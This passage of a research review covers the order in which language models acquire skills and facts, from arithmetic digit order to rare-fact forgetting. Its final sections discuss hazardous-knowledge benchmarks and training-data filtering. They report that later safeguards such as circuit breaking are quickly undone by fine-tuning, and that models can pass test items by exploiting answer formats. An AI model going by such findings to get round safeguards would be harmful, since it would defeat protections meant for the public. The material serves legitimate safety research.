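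Exponents are more informative because the explanations lead to different predictions for them. Children learn them late, perhaps because the notation is abstract, but a model could memorise the few squares and cubes of small numbers if they are common enough in its data. The training data of Olmo and Pythia are public, so researchers could count how often each of the 44 skills occurs and check whether school grade still predicts the order among skills that occur equally often. Mishra told Ai2 that access to Olmo's data had helped the team form hypotheses about how the data affects the order, which is not the same as testing them.

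### Addition from the highest digit down

Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, avoided the problem of frequency by training small transformers only on arithmetic. In the main experiment, a model with about 10.6 million parameters learned from a million sums of four random numbers between 0 and 999. Each digit was a separate token, and the researchers tracked the error on each digit of the answer.

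The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the ones. It learned more slowly but in the same order when the training data gave every answer backwards (0471 for 1740), even though this format ought to favour the school method, since the model can work out each carry before it needs it. The learning order also stayed the same when the answer digits were written in either of two scrambled orders. With two other ways of representing token positions, the model again learned the thousands, then the hundreds, then the tens, but it had not learned the ones digit after more than 2 million steps.

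The model's errors were roughly normally distributed around the correct total, and their spread shrank during training, as if the model were refining an estimate. The model's order is the reverse of column addition, but it resembles how people estimate a total by adding only the leading digits.

To test whether the lower digits depend on the higher ones, the researchers replaced one digit of every answer in the training data with a random digit. The table shows the results for answers written backwards.

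| Digit made random | Effect on the other digits |
|---|---|
| Thousands | most lower digits still at chance after 400,000 steps |
| Hundreds | tens only partly learned, ones not learned |
| Tens | all learned |
| Ones | all learned |

With answers in the normal order, a random thousands digit again prevented the model from learning the lower digits. A random hundreds digit only delayed this, and the model learned the tens at about step 125,000 instead of 25,000 and the ones at about 200,000 instead of 40,000. The school method finds the ones digit without using any other digit of the answer, yet these models could not learn it when the thousands digit was random. The thousands digit was therefore a prerequisite for learning the lower digits, even though the school method works it out last. This also fits the experiment by Chen, Roberts and colleagues in which practice on the tens digit helped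 a model learn the ones digit.

### Why only the top digit gives an early signal

Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps in guessing another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here X is a digit in the question, Y is a digit in the answer, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. The result is zero if knowing X does not change the probability of any value of Y.

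In the earlier sum, 349 + 102 + 382 + 907, a model might at first use only the 9 at the start of 907. When the other three numbers are random, the total reaches 2,000 about 81% of the time if the fourth number begins with 9, but only about 19% of the time if it is below 100. The first digit of a number therefore helps predict the thousands digit of the total. In this sum, the 9 suggests a larger total than the true one, and the 1 of 102 suggests a smaller one. A model can combine many weak hints like these, and each lowers its loss a little.

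The 7 at the end of 907 doesn't help the model predict the final 0 of 1740, because the last digits of the other three numbers could add up to anything. Each possible final digit still has a 10% chance, even if the model uses three of the four last digits. Its predictions improve only when it uses all four correctly, so partial progress on the ones digit earns no reward. The same is true of the hundreds and tens digits as long as the model handles them separately.

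Once the model can predict the thousands digit, the hundreds digit becomes easier. Among totals from 1,000 to 1,999, the hundreds digit is 9 about 26% of the time if one of the numbers begins with 9, and about 9% of the time if that number is below 100. Knowing the thousands digit has turned a useless hint into a useful one. In general, the researchers prove that for random numbers

I(a_i; e_i) = 0 but I(a_i; e_i | c_(i−1)) > 0

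where a_i is a digit of one of the numbers (hundreds, tens or ones), e_i is the digit of the answer in the same place, and c_(i−1) is the carry from that place into the next higher one. Each digit that the model learns gives it information about a carry, which makes the next digit down learnable.

As evidence, the researchers computed the same quantities from the model's predictions during training and found that each sharp drop in loss came when one of them rose to its value in the data. This is weaker support than it looks, because a model that has learned to predict the hundreds digit must show the right statistical link between that digit and the question, whatever led it to learn the digit. The experiments with random digits are a better test because they remove the supposed signal and show whether learning stops.

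Their details mostly fit the account too. The carry out of the hundreds column affects only the thousands digit, so making that digit random removes all trace of the carry. The carry out of the tens column usually affects only the hundreds digit, but it occasionally changes the thousands digit too, for example when a total of 1,990 becomes 2,000. That leaves a faint signal when the hundreds digit is random, which may be why models still learned the tens digit partly or late. A similar signal may explain why models still learned the ones digit when the tens digit was random.

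### Multiplication, comparison and sorting

The same kind of hint may explain the order in multiplication. Zhao and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, as in 345901 × 8 = 2767208. The models worked down from the highest digit, but they also quickly learned the ones digit, well before many of the digits in between. Unlike the ones digit of a four-number sum, the ones digit of such a product depends on only two digits, and either one alone can narrow down the answer. For instance, if the long number ends in 5, the product must end in 0 or 5.

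People compare two numbers of equal length from the left and stop at the first difference. Models trained to compare four-digit numbers instead learned all four digit places in parallel, and the skills briefly interfered with each other. Between about steps 200 and 500, while the models were learning when to answer "equal", they got worse at comparing numbers that differed only in the thousands digit.

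In sorting, such interference lasted until the end of training. A model asked to sort a list containing 6589 and 6682 might return 6582 and 6689, which combine digits from both. A teacher would probably not expect a pupil who can sort numbers to change them. Such errors occurred in 6.6% of test lists in which comparing the hundreds digits gave the opposite order to comparing the ones digits, as in this example, and in 3.6% of lists in which both gave the same order.

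### Larger models and worked steps

Models with 20 million and 100 million parameters had the same pattern of errors on addition, with the higher digits ahead of the lower ones. So did a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters when the researchers fine-tuned it on the sums, even though it had already read a large and varied corpus. Zhao and colleagues also gave models scratchpads, which are intermediate steps written out before the answer:

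349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 100(3 + 1 + 3 + 9) + 10(4 + 0 + 8 + 0) + 1(9 + 2 + 2 + 7) = 100(16) + 10(12) + 1(20) = 1740

The reverse order persisted with this scratchpad and with a shorter one that left out the column totals, although the exact course of learning differed. Neither scratchpad fully tests the school method, because both list the hundreds first and don't carry from one column to the next. A scratchpad that included carrying might change the order.

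The researchers also gave ten open language models school word problems with extra purchases to add up, and accuracy fell as the sums grew longer. This test measured how reliable finished models are, so it doesn't show the order in which they learned skills.

The main limit is that the mathematical result assumes every digit is random, whereas ordinary text contains many sums like 2 + 3, which have no higher digits to learn first. Pythia's early success with sums within 5 suggests that pretrained models may well learn to add ones digits from such examples. The fine-tuned Pythia model must have been trained on some of these sums, but the experiment measured only how it learned a new format with four long numbers. Zhao and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions too widely before others have tested more tasks and models.

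### When the training method changes the order

If a task had a fixed difficulty for models, the training method should not affect which versions of it they master first. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can be combined to reach 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

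The researchers sorted solutions by their structure. A balanced expression, such as (A − B) ÷ (C − D), has two equally complicated sides. A left-heavy one, such as (B − C ÷ D) ÷ A, has the complicated part first, and a right-heavy one, such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), has it last. Random puzzle generators produce far more of some structures than others. They can build A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. To make all structures about equally common, the researchers chose the structure first and then found numbers to fit.

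In one study, Qwen2.5 models learned by reinforcement learning to solve puzzles with three and four numbers. The models produced their own attempts and received most of the reward only for a correct answer. They mastered balanced structures first and generally had the most trouble with right-heavy ones. The table shows how often final answers with each structure were correct when the last operation carried out was a division.

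| Structure | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The two unbalanced structures contain the same operations at the same depth, so counting steps would rate them as equally difficult. Park and colleagues suggest that right-heavy expressions are harder because the model writes from left to right and has to write "A ÷" before it has worked out the complicated part that follows. Right-heavy expressions were much harder only for the smallest model, and for subtraction the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on them (86%) than on left-heavy ones (84%).

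When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct solutions, the model learned the structures in a different order, and right-heavy ones no longer lagged behind. A likely reason is that a model learning by trial and error gets little reward for a structure until it happens to complete one correctly, whereas supervised fine-tuning shows it every structure from the start. The puzzles can be the same under both methods, so a structure's difficulty must depend partly on how the model is trained.

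People might also struggle with right-heavy puzzles. To make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, a player has to find 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which few would think of quickly. The study did not compare models with human players, so we can't tell from it whether the order under reinforcement learning matches the human one. Its results do show that at most one of the two orders can match the human order.

### Words in children and models

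Researchers have a direct record of the order in which children learn words. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared it with the order in four language models of 37 to 109 million parameters, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT. They used 611 words from a standard checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. They counted a word as learned by children at the age when half of all children say it, and by a model when the model's average loss on that word had fallen halfway from the random-guessing level to its minimum.

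| | Models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Variation that word frequency alone explains | 91–94% | 1% |
| Concrete words, such as names of objects | no significant effect | earlier |
| Longer words | earlier | later |
| Words that occur in longer sentences | later in three of the four | later |

Children also learned nouns before verbs and adjectives, and function words such as "the" last. GPT-2 and one of the older networks learned adjectives and verbs before nouns and function words. Chang and Bergen suggest that children learn nouns early because nouns often name things they can see and touch. This doesn't help models, which have only the text. The researchers suspect that models learn short words later because short words tend to have more meanings.

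The contrast in the first row is real but exaggerated. Children learn very common function words late, which hides much of the effect of frequency. That effect was significant once the researchers controlled for word class and the other factors. The researchers also counted word frequency in the exact text the models were trained on, but for the children they had to use recordings of speech to other children.

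The test for models also favours frequent words. Suppose random guessing gives a loss of 15 bits (−log₂ p) on a word and the model eventually reaches 3, so the threshold is 9, halfway between them. If the word makes up one in 128 tokens, a model that has learned only its frequency has a loss of 7 bits and passes. If the word makes up one in 16,384 tokens, knowing only its frequency gives a loss of 14 bits, so the model must also learn something about context to pass. A child who says "the" has presumably learned more about the word than its frequency.

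*Language acquisition* (2023) compared 48 GPT-2 models with 54 children between 18 months and 6 years old and found that the models, like the children, tended to learn language skills in a systematic order. Rearranging the training text to match the human sequence seems to have limited influence on the models' order, since Elgaar and Amiri found that ordering the text by age of acquisition did not change the sequence of training phases.

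### Where human judgement is a useful guide

The order in which models learn skills best matches human ideas of difficulty for whole tasks that differ greatly in length or complexity, such as adding small numbers and solving equations. The harder task usually contains the easier one and is rarer in text, so a teacher's ranking can be right even if difficulty itself doesn't affect the order of learning. This fits the broad order in the public checkpoints, where models learned copying early and multistep arithmetic late.

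Within a single task, the order in which models learn the steps matches human expectations less closely. Teachers order steps so that each one uses results the pupil already has, but a model trains on complete answers and can first learn whichever part is easiest to predict. An expert's list of steps also describes only one way to do a task, and a model may learn those steps in reverse order or in parallel, or learn a different method.

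Human rankings are also unreliable when people find a skill easy or hard for reasons that don't apply to a model. Children learn the word "ball" early because they play with balls, and they find spelling backwards easier than models do because they read letters rather than tokens. A rule that pupils find abstract may amount to a short list of common facts for a model. In these cases, how often a skill appears in the training data and what hints the data contains are probably better guides than the age at which people learn it.

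## When rare facts are learned

A model can learn a procedure such as addition from every example that uses it, whatever the numbers are. But it can learn a rare fact, such as the birthplace of a minor poet, only from passages that state it, because nothing else in the data implies it. Between those passages, training on other text changes the same weights and can gradually erase the fact.

### Gaining and losing a fact

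This account comes from *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024; a different Chang). The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed training OLMo models from saved checkpoints and added the passages to the normal data. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or reworded each time. Others appeared only once. At every step, the researchers measured the log-probability the model gave to the missing end of a sentence about each passage.

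Each exposure raised this log-probability over the next few steps, and then it fell again. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion. But a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on about 170 billion, so the additional pretraining did not help the model learn facts faster.

If R is the share of the gain that remains and t is the time since the last exposure, then

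R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For the larger model, a (the fraction of the gain lost with each tenfold increase in steps since the last exposure) was between 0.14 and 0.26. With a = 0.2, the model loses a fifth of the gain between 100 and 1,000 steps, and another fifth between 1,000 and 10,000. Word-for-word repeats produced a larger gain than reworded ones, but that gain faded faster, and the two ended up at a similar level.

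If this line is extended, the gain would reach zero between about 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens after the last exposure. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", a spacing between exposures beyond which a model can't accumulate a fact. A fact that occurs 100 times in OLMo 2's 3.90 trillion pretraining tokens comes up once every 39 billion tokens, so each exposure would add to what the model retained from earlier ones. A fact that occurs three times comes up once every 1.3 trillion tokens, and the model would forget it completely in between, however long training lasted.

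These thresholds are rough because the team tracked forgetting for only 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, and extrapolated even the shortest threshold to more than ten times that length. The threshold also depends on the training recipe, and dropped below 9 billion tokens with batches a sixteenth of the size.

### The plateau before recall

A model must also learn how to recall facts in general. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers only on invented biographies, each giving six facts about a person, such as birthplace and employer. They tested each model on sentences whose wording it had never seen for that person, so it could not pass by repeating a memorised sentence.

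The models first learned how common each answer was, for instance which cities were frequent birthplaces. Their loss then plateaued for a long time at the lowest level achievable from these frequencies alone. They began to connect people with their own facts only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so this agrees with the quantization hypothesis, in which learning time is proportional to 1/frequency.

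During the plateau, the models developed attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer is needed. To test whether the lack of these patterns was delaying learning, the researchers trained a new model from scratch but replaced its attention patterns with those of a checkpoint from another run. The new model had no plateau when the checkpoint came from after the other run's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 than with untrained ones, probably because the early patterns focused on the type of question rather than the name.

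Recall is therefore a procedure that all the facts share. A model can learn it from a few people who appear often and then use it for everyone else. The plateau was shorter when some people were much more common than others, and models trained first on a subset of the people ended up storing more facts than models trained on everyone throughout. In ordinary pretraining, a model probably learns this procedure from well-known facts, long before it has read most rare facts more than a few times.

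### The critical mixing ratio

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied how well models learn facts when much of their training data is other text. They mixed invented biographies into educational web pages and trained models with Pythia's design on the mixture. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, in different wording each time it appeared. The mixing ratio r is the share of training tokens that came from the biographies. All the runs in the table used 32 billion tokens. Random guessing would get 0.44% of the answers right.

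| Mixing ratio | 70 million parameters, 320,000 people | 410 million parameters, 1.28 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | under 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.4% | under 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.8% | not tested |
| 30% | 7.3% | under 0.5% |
| 35% | 27.5% | not tested |
| 40% | 40.4% | about 80% |
| 45% | 58.1% | not tested |

The results for the smaller model are averages over three seeds, which gave similar results. The loss on the biographies changed just as abruptly, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the jump. The researchers also saw a jump when they kept the ratio fixed and varied the model's size from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

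To test whether the models below the critical ratio had simply not read each biography often enough, the researchers continued the 70-million-parameter run at 20% to 512 billion tokens. By then the model had read each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. The larger model's accuracy was also near zero after a run four times as long as usual, with about 200 exposures per biography.

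In another experiment, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 400 times in every run, but the biographies were mixed with different amounts of web text. The model got 87% of the answers right when biographies made up 80% of the data, 40% when they made up 40%, and 0.5% when they made up 20%. The number of exposures can't explain these differences, because it was about the same in every run.

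The share of biographies in a corpus matters only because it sets how often each fact appears. The biographies in this experiment covered hundreds of thousands of people, so even at a share of 30%, any one biography appeared in the smaller model's training data only about once every 100 million tokens. No developer would devote that much of a corpus to biographies. OLMo 2, for example, takes less than 0.1% of its tokens from Wikipedia.

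For the same reason, throwing some data away can help. At a ratio of 20%, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept only 720,000 of them and repeated those more often, accuracy rose to 40%, but when they kept 800,000, it was 1.2%.

Gu and colleagues also found thresholds for procedures, with similar jumps when they mixed in problems on the slope of a line or a task of finding the largest of 30 numbers below 100. On the second task, the 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples, out of 10⁶⁰ possible lists. Always answering 99 would be right 26% of the time, so the model had learned something that applied to new lists. By contrast, reading more biographies would not have taught it the birthplace of a person it had not read about.

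### Capacity as a knapsack

The 70-million-parameter model had room for the biographies, since it learned most of them when they made up 80% of the data. Gu and colleagues explain its failure at lower ratios by comparing training to packing a knapsack with a weight limit, where it is best to take the items with the most value per kilogram. A model's capacity is also limited, and they assume that full training fills it with whatever reduces the average loss most per bit.

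A bit spent on a fact reduces the average loss in proportion to the fact's frequency, f. A bit spent on web text is worth a lot while the model knows little and less as it learns more, because the lowest achievable loss on web text follows a power law:

F(M) = C + A M^(−α)

Here M is the model's capacity, C is the floor, and A and α are constants. One more bit reduces this loss by αA M^(−α−1). If web text makes up nearly all the data, the fact is worth storing only when f is greater than that amount, which gives a threshold frequency of

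f* ∝ M^(−(α+1))

All the biographies are equally common, so they become worth storing at the same point, which is why accuracy jumps.

Suppose that a model with 100 million parameters learns only facts that occur at least once per 100 million tokens, and that the minor poet's birthplace occurs once per billion. A bit used for web text reduces the average loss ten times as much as a bit used for the birthplace, so the model doesn't learn the birthplace. Training for ten times as long doesn't change this, because it adds web text and mentions of the poet in the same proportion. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 for their web text. At that value, a further bit used for web text in a model with 1 billion parameters reduces the loss only 1/19 as much as in the small model (10^−1.283). This is about half as much as a bit used for the birthplace would reduce it, so the larger model learns the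 fact from the same corpus.

To test the law, the researchers trained models of different sizes on 10,000 biographies, some repeated more often than others, and found the frequency at which each model's accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152, compared with the predicted 1.283. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts 14 times rarer, instead of the predicted 19 times. The researchers also used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about real people, places and works, with Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. Within the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about more obscure subjects, though the rate of improvement differed between families. The relation was so loose that when the researchers used it to estimate GPT-4's size, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion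 to 3.3 trillion parameters.

The theory describes an ideal learner that has finished training, so it leaves out forgetting and the plateau before recall. A model that still does no better than chance after 3,000 exposures might never learn the biographies, or it might be on a very long plateau.

An experiment on real text shows how hard it is to separate the effects of capacity and forgetting. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right for the roughly two dozen elements that appear least often in its training data. The researchers added a bank of extra parameters, from which the model fetches a small part for each document according to its topic, and accuracy on the rare elements rose to 83%. The researchers attribute this to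 reduced forgetting, because training on unrelated topics no longer overwrites the fetched parameters. But the bank as a whole also adds a lot of capacity, which could explain the improvement too.

### How well frequency predicts recall in public checkpoints

For the facts that people usually test, a model with 7 billion parameters finishes most of its learning early. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the checkpoints of an OLMo model. In English, the model answered about 80% of the questions correctly after 209 billion tokens and hardly improved over the next 1.5 trillion.

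The team estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its answer. After 41 billion training tokens, the logarithm of this count correlated weakly with the model's chance of recalling the fact. The correlation was 0.95 after 125 billion tokens and 0.93 after 1.7 trillion. In the larger Pythia models, a correlation with frequency appeared at a similar point, after about 136 billion tokens.

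These correlations are for groups of facts, because the model's answer about a single fact is only right or wrong and doesn't show how likely recall was. Frequency predicts the recall of individual facts less well. Liu and colleagues chose the best frequency cut-off for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it. These predictions were correct for 60 to 84% of facts, depending on the language. In English they were correct for 82%, but predicting that the model would recall every fact would have been correct for about 80%.

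Many of the errors, including 384 in Catalan, involved rare facts that the model recalled anyway. The researchers attribute most such cases to transfer from English, in which the same facts were common. This transfer happened mainly early in training and mostly for facts about names, which are often spelled alike in languages that use the Latin alphabet. Counting a fact's occurrences in one language can therefore greatly understate how much evidence a model has had for it.

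To count mentions more precisely, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled the people, places and other things mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team". They then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the labelled text. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer of a question predicted accuracy better than page views did. This is a weakness in the PopQA test of the threshold law, which used page views.

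Gottesman and colleagues then tested the largest model on PopQA every 20,000 steps and compared its answers with the facts it had read in between. The model learned common facts more often than rare ones, but also forgot them more often. It forgot 5.2% of the facts it had read in more than 1,000 passages, and learned 8% of those it had read in ten or fewer. They conclude that frequency alone does not determine when a model learns or forgets a fact. Wording may also matter, since among the most common facts, the ones the model answered correctly had more often appeared with both names written out.

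The share of facts learned was highest in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. This may be because later text overwrites less at lower learning rates, even if the model also gains less from each exposure. Learning about countries peaked between steps 80,000 and 100,000, but learning about religions peaked earlier, between steps 60,000 and 80,000. Some of the rare facts that seem to have been learned may be lucky guesses, because a model that has learned the most common religion among bishops will get many bishops' religions right without knowing anything about them individually.

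### Teaching a model chosen facts

Developers can adjust how often a fact appears during training, instead of only counting its mentions afterwards. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) did this while training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability that the model gave to facts about invented subjects. It then made the relevant texts more or less common in the upcoming data to keep that probability close to a planned rising curve. At the end of training, the probability was 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

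The texts for this experiment took up 26 million tokens, or about 0.012% of the training data. Under one particular schedule, that was enough for modest recall of several texts. It isn't necessarily the minimum, and fewer tokens might be enough if the texts appeared mainly near the end of training.

Adding facts to a finished model is harder. In continued pretraining, developers train a finished model on new text, again by next-token prediction. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) did this to three models with updated versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles. It chose 100 people and places, some common and some rare in pretraining data, and asked the models ten questions about each after every pass through the articles. Loss on the articles fell steadily, but the models gained and lost knowledge of the common subjects between passes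 and seemed to learn little about the rare ones. In a run of 100 passes over a smaller set, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

The contrast between common and rare subjects depends heavily on a threshold. Mousavi and colleagues counted a subject as learned when average recall over its ten questions reached 60%. The average scores tell a different story:

| Model | Common subjects, before and at best | Rare subjects, before and at best |
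|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49% → 56% | 33% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 63% | 44% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% → 50% | 22% → 33% |

Recall rose by about the same amount for both groups. Rare subjects started lower, so fewer of them crossed the 60% threshold, while common subjects near 60% could cross it in either direction after small changes. The models did learn less than the articles contained. With the right article in the prompt, OLMo's recall for rare subjects reached 61%. But the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and training all the weights might give different results.

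### When learning time is proportional to 1/frequency

The quantization hypothesis assumes that a model needs a fixed number of exposures to learn something. Gu and colleagues found that this holds for common facts. When the mixing ratio, r, was above 40%, the time the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/r. Below 40%, the time grew much faster as r fell. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as long as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher ratios.

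A simple model of forgetting gives both results. Suppose that each exposure strengthens a fact by g and that the model loses a fixed share λ of that strength with every token of training. (Real forgetting slows down over time, so this is only an illustration.) A fact with frequency f then levels off at a strength of gf/λ. If recall requires strength L, the threshold frequency is f* = λL/g, and the time to learn a more common fact is

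T = −(1/λ) ln(1 − f*/f)

| Frequency, compared with the threshold | Exposures needed, compared with a very common fact |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.05 times as many |
| 2 times | 1.4 times as many |
| 1.1 times | 2.6 times as many |
| at or below the threshold | never learned |

The rule that a model learns a fact after a fixed number of exposures is almost exact for facts ten times more common than the threshold. The model learns facts close to the threshold later than the rule predicts, and it never learns facts below the threshold, although the rule predicts that it will. Among the facts it does learn, the model still tends to learn the more common ones first.

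The knapsack argument also implies a threshold, and the evidence doesn't yet show which explanation matters more. Both fit the finding that larger models learn rarer facts, because larger models also seem to forget more slowly. At the checkpoint after about 500 billion tokens, Chang and colleagues expected the 1-billion-parameter model to forget a fact completely if its appearances were 13 to 52 billion tokens apart. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the spacing was roughly 90 to 760 billion tokens.

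Under either explanation, if a small trial model learns none of a set of rare facts, developers can't tell from this whether a larger model will learn them from the same data. The same problem affects developers who filter hazardous text out of a corpus. If the filter leaves one mention of a fact per billion tokens, the 100-million-parameter model in the example of the poet would not learn the fact, but the 1-billion-parameter model would.

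## What is known about hazardous knowledge and skills

A model learns a fact only if the fact appears often enough in its training data, so the amount of public text on a dangerous subject should affect when, or whether, a model learns it. The amount of public text differs greatly between computer security, specialist biology and chemistry, and hands-on laboratory work.

### How much text each subject has

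Computer security has a large public literature. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, ran a classifier over FineWeb, a web corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, and flagged 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens, or about 0.6% of the corpus. If Pythia's data had the same share, each training step would include about 12,600 tokens of security text. The team also collected public tutorials, tool manuals and reports by security testers, which explain procedures step by step. Models get further practice from ordinary code, since many security tasks involve reading programs. Individual facts can still be rare. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), in *MiST*, point out that much of the field's knowledge is in compact expert sources, such as records of single software flaws.

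Biological knowledge that could be misused appears mostly in specialist research papers. The WMDP project, which built a test of hazardous knowledge, collected 24,453 papers on such subjects. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for similar material in *Deep Ignorance*. At one setting, it flagged 0.94% of the documents in a web corpus and 2.02% of those in a smaller corpus rich in academic papers. The flagged documents included much harmless medical text. These counts and the security figures come from different methods, so any comparison is rough. Specialist chemistry probably resembles biology, but none of these projects measured it. Facts that appear in only a few papers can easily fall below the critical mixing ratio, under which a model learns almost none of them.

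Laboratory workers often don't write down what they learn by doing. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of such knowledge. OpenAI wrote the questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, aiming to make them obscure to anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. All the models tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, but none scored above the experts' consensus score of 80%. Models can therefore learn or infer some of this knowledge from text, or at least recognise the right answer among several.

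Language models that have hazardous knowledge may not help novices use it in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory, in which access to language models did not help novices complete the main sequence of tasks. Few people in either group finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to show than to describe.

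### The WMDP test

Most research on hazardous knowledge in language models uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They designed the questions to be safe to publish by covering precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. A precursor is something a person would need to know on the way to a hazardous result, a neighbour is a less sensitive topic close to a hazardous one, and a component is one part of something hazardous, such as a part of attack software. The researchers also removed sensitive and export-controlled information, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

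The first version had 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026) gives the current numbers as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

The experts chose the topics by working out what an attacker would need at each stage. The precursors were therefore chosen as prerequisites, and the test provides no evidence that a model learns them before the hazardous knowledge.

Li and colleagues regard a low score as more informative than a high one, because a model that fails probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model that passes may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory.

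Some questions don't test the intended knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273. If the models had guessed at random, this would have happened for about 20. An acquisition time based on 50% accuracy on the full biology test could therefore show mainly when a model learned to exploit multiple-choice questions. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people checked 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge.

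### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using 500 billion tokens of web text for pretraining and a further 50 billion tokens of mixed data for annealing. Half of the annealing data was web text, and most of the rest was academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and instruction examples.

The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This took out 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter sent the same documents to a classifier and removed only those it flagged, which came to 4.96% of the annealing documents. Each filtered model's data was filtered in both phases, so the experiment can't show the effect of filtering only one.

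The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The multiple-choice column leaves out the 405 guessable questions. For the next column, the model saw no answer options, and software compared the probability the model gave each answer. Random guessing would score 25% in both columns.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
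|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong | Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Weak | Weak | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Weak | Strong | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

With the options hidden, all the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, while their general scores hardly changed. Their multiple-choice scores remained above chance, perhaps because the models had learned general tricks for such questions. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the drop from 43%, because a filtered and an unfiltered model both improved by about two points after more training on multiple-choice questions, and the gap remained. The differences between filters are too small to rank them, since each multiple-choice score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

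The models probably learned this knowledge from a small part of the text that the filters removed. In one evaluation, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. For example, even the weak filter removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19.

### Whether the knowledge was missing or hidden

To check whether the filtered models had knowledge that the tests missed, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the 24,453 papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models that had learned the hazardous knowledge and were then trained to suppress it. Such later safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

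In another test, fine-tuning on only harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores, apparently because they had never learned most of the hazardous material, whereas circuit breaking had only made it harder to reach.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, and they did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but left the reading skills needed to use them.

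### Medicine as a stand-in

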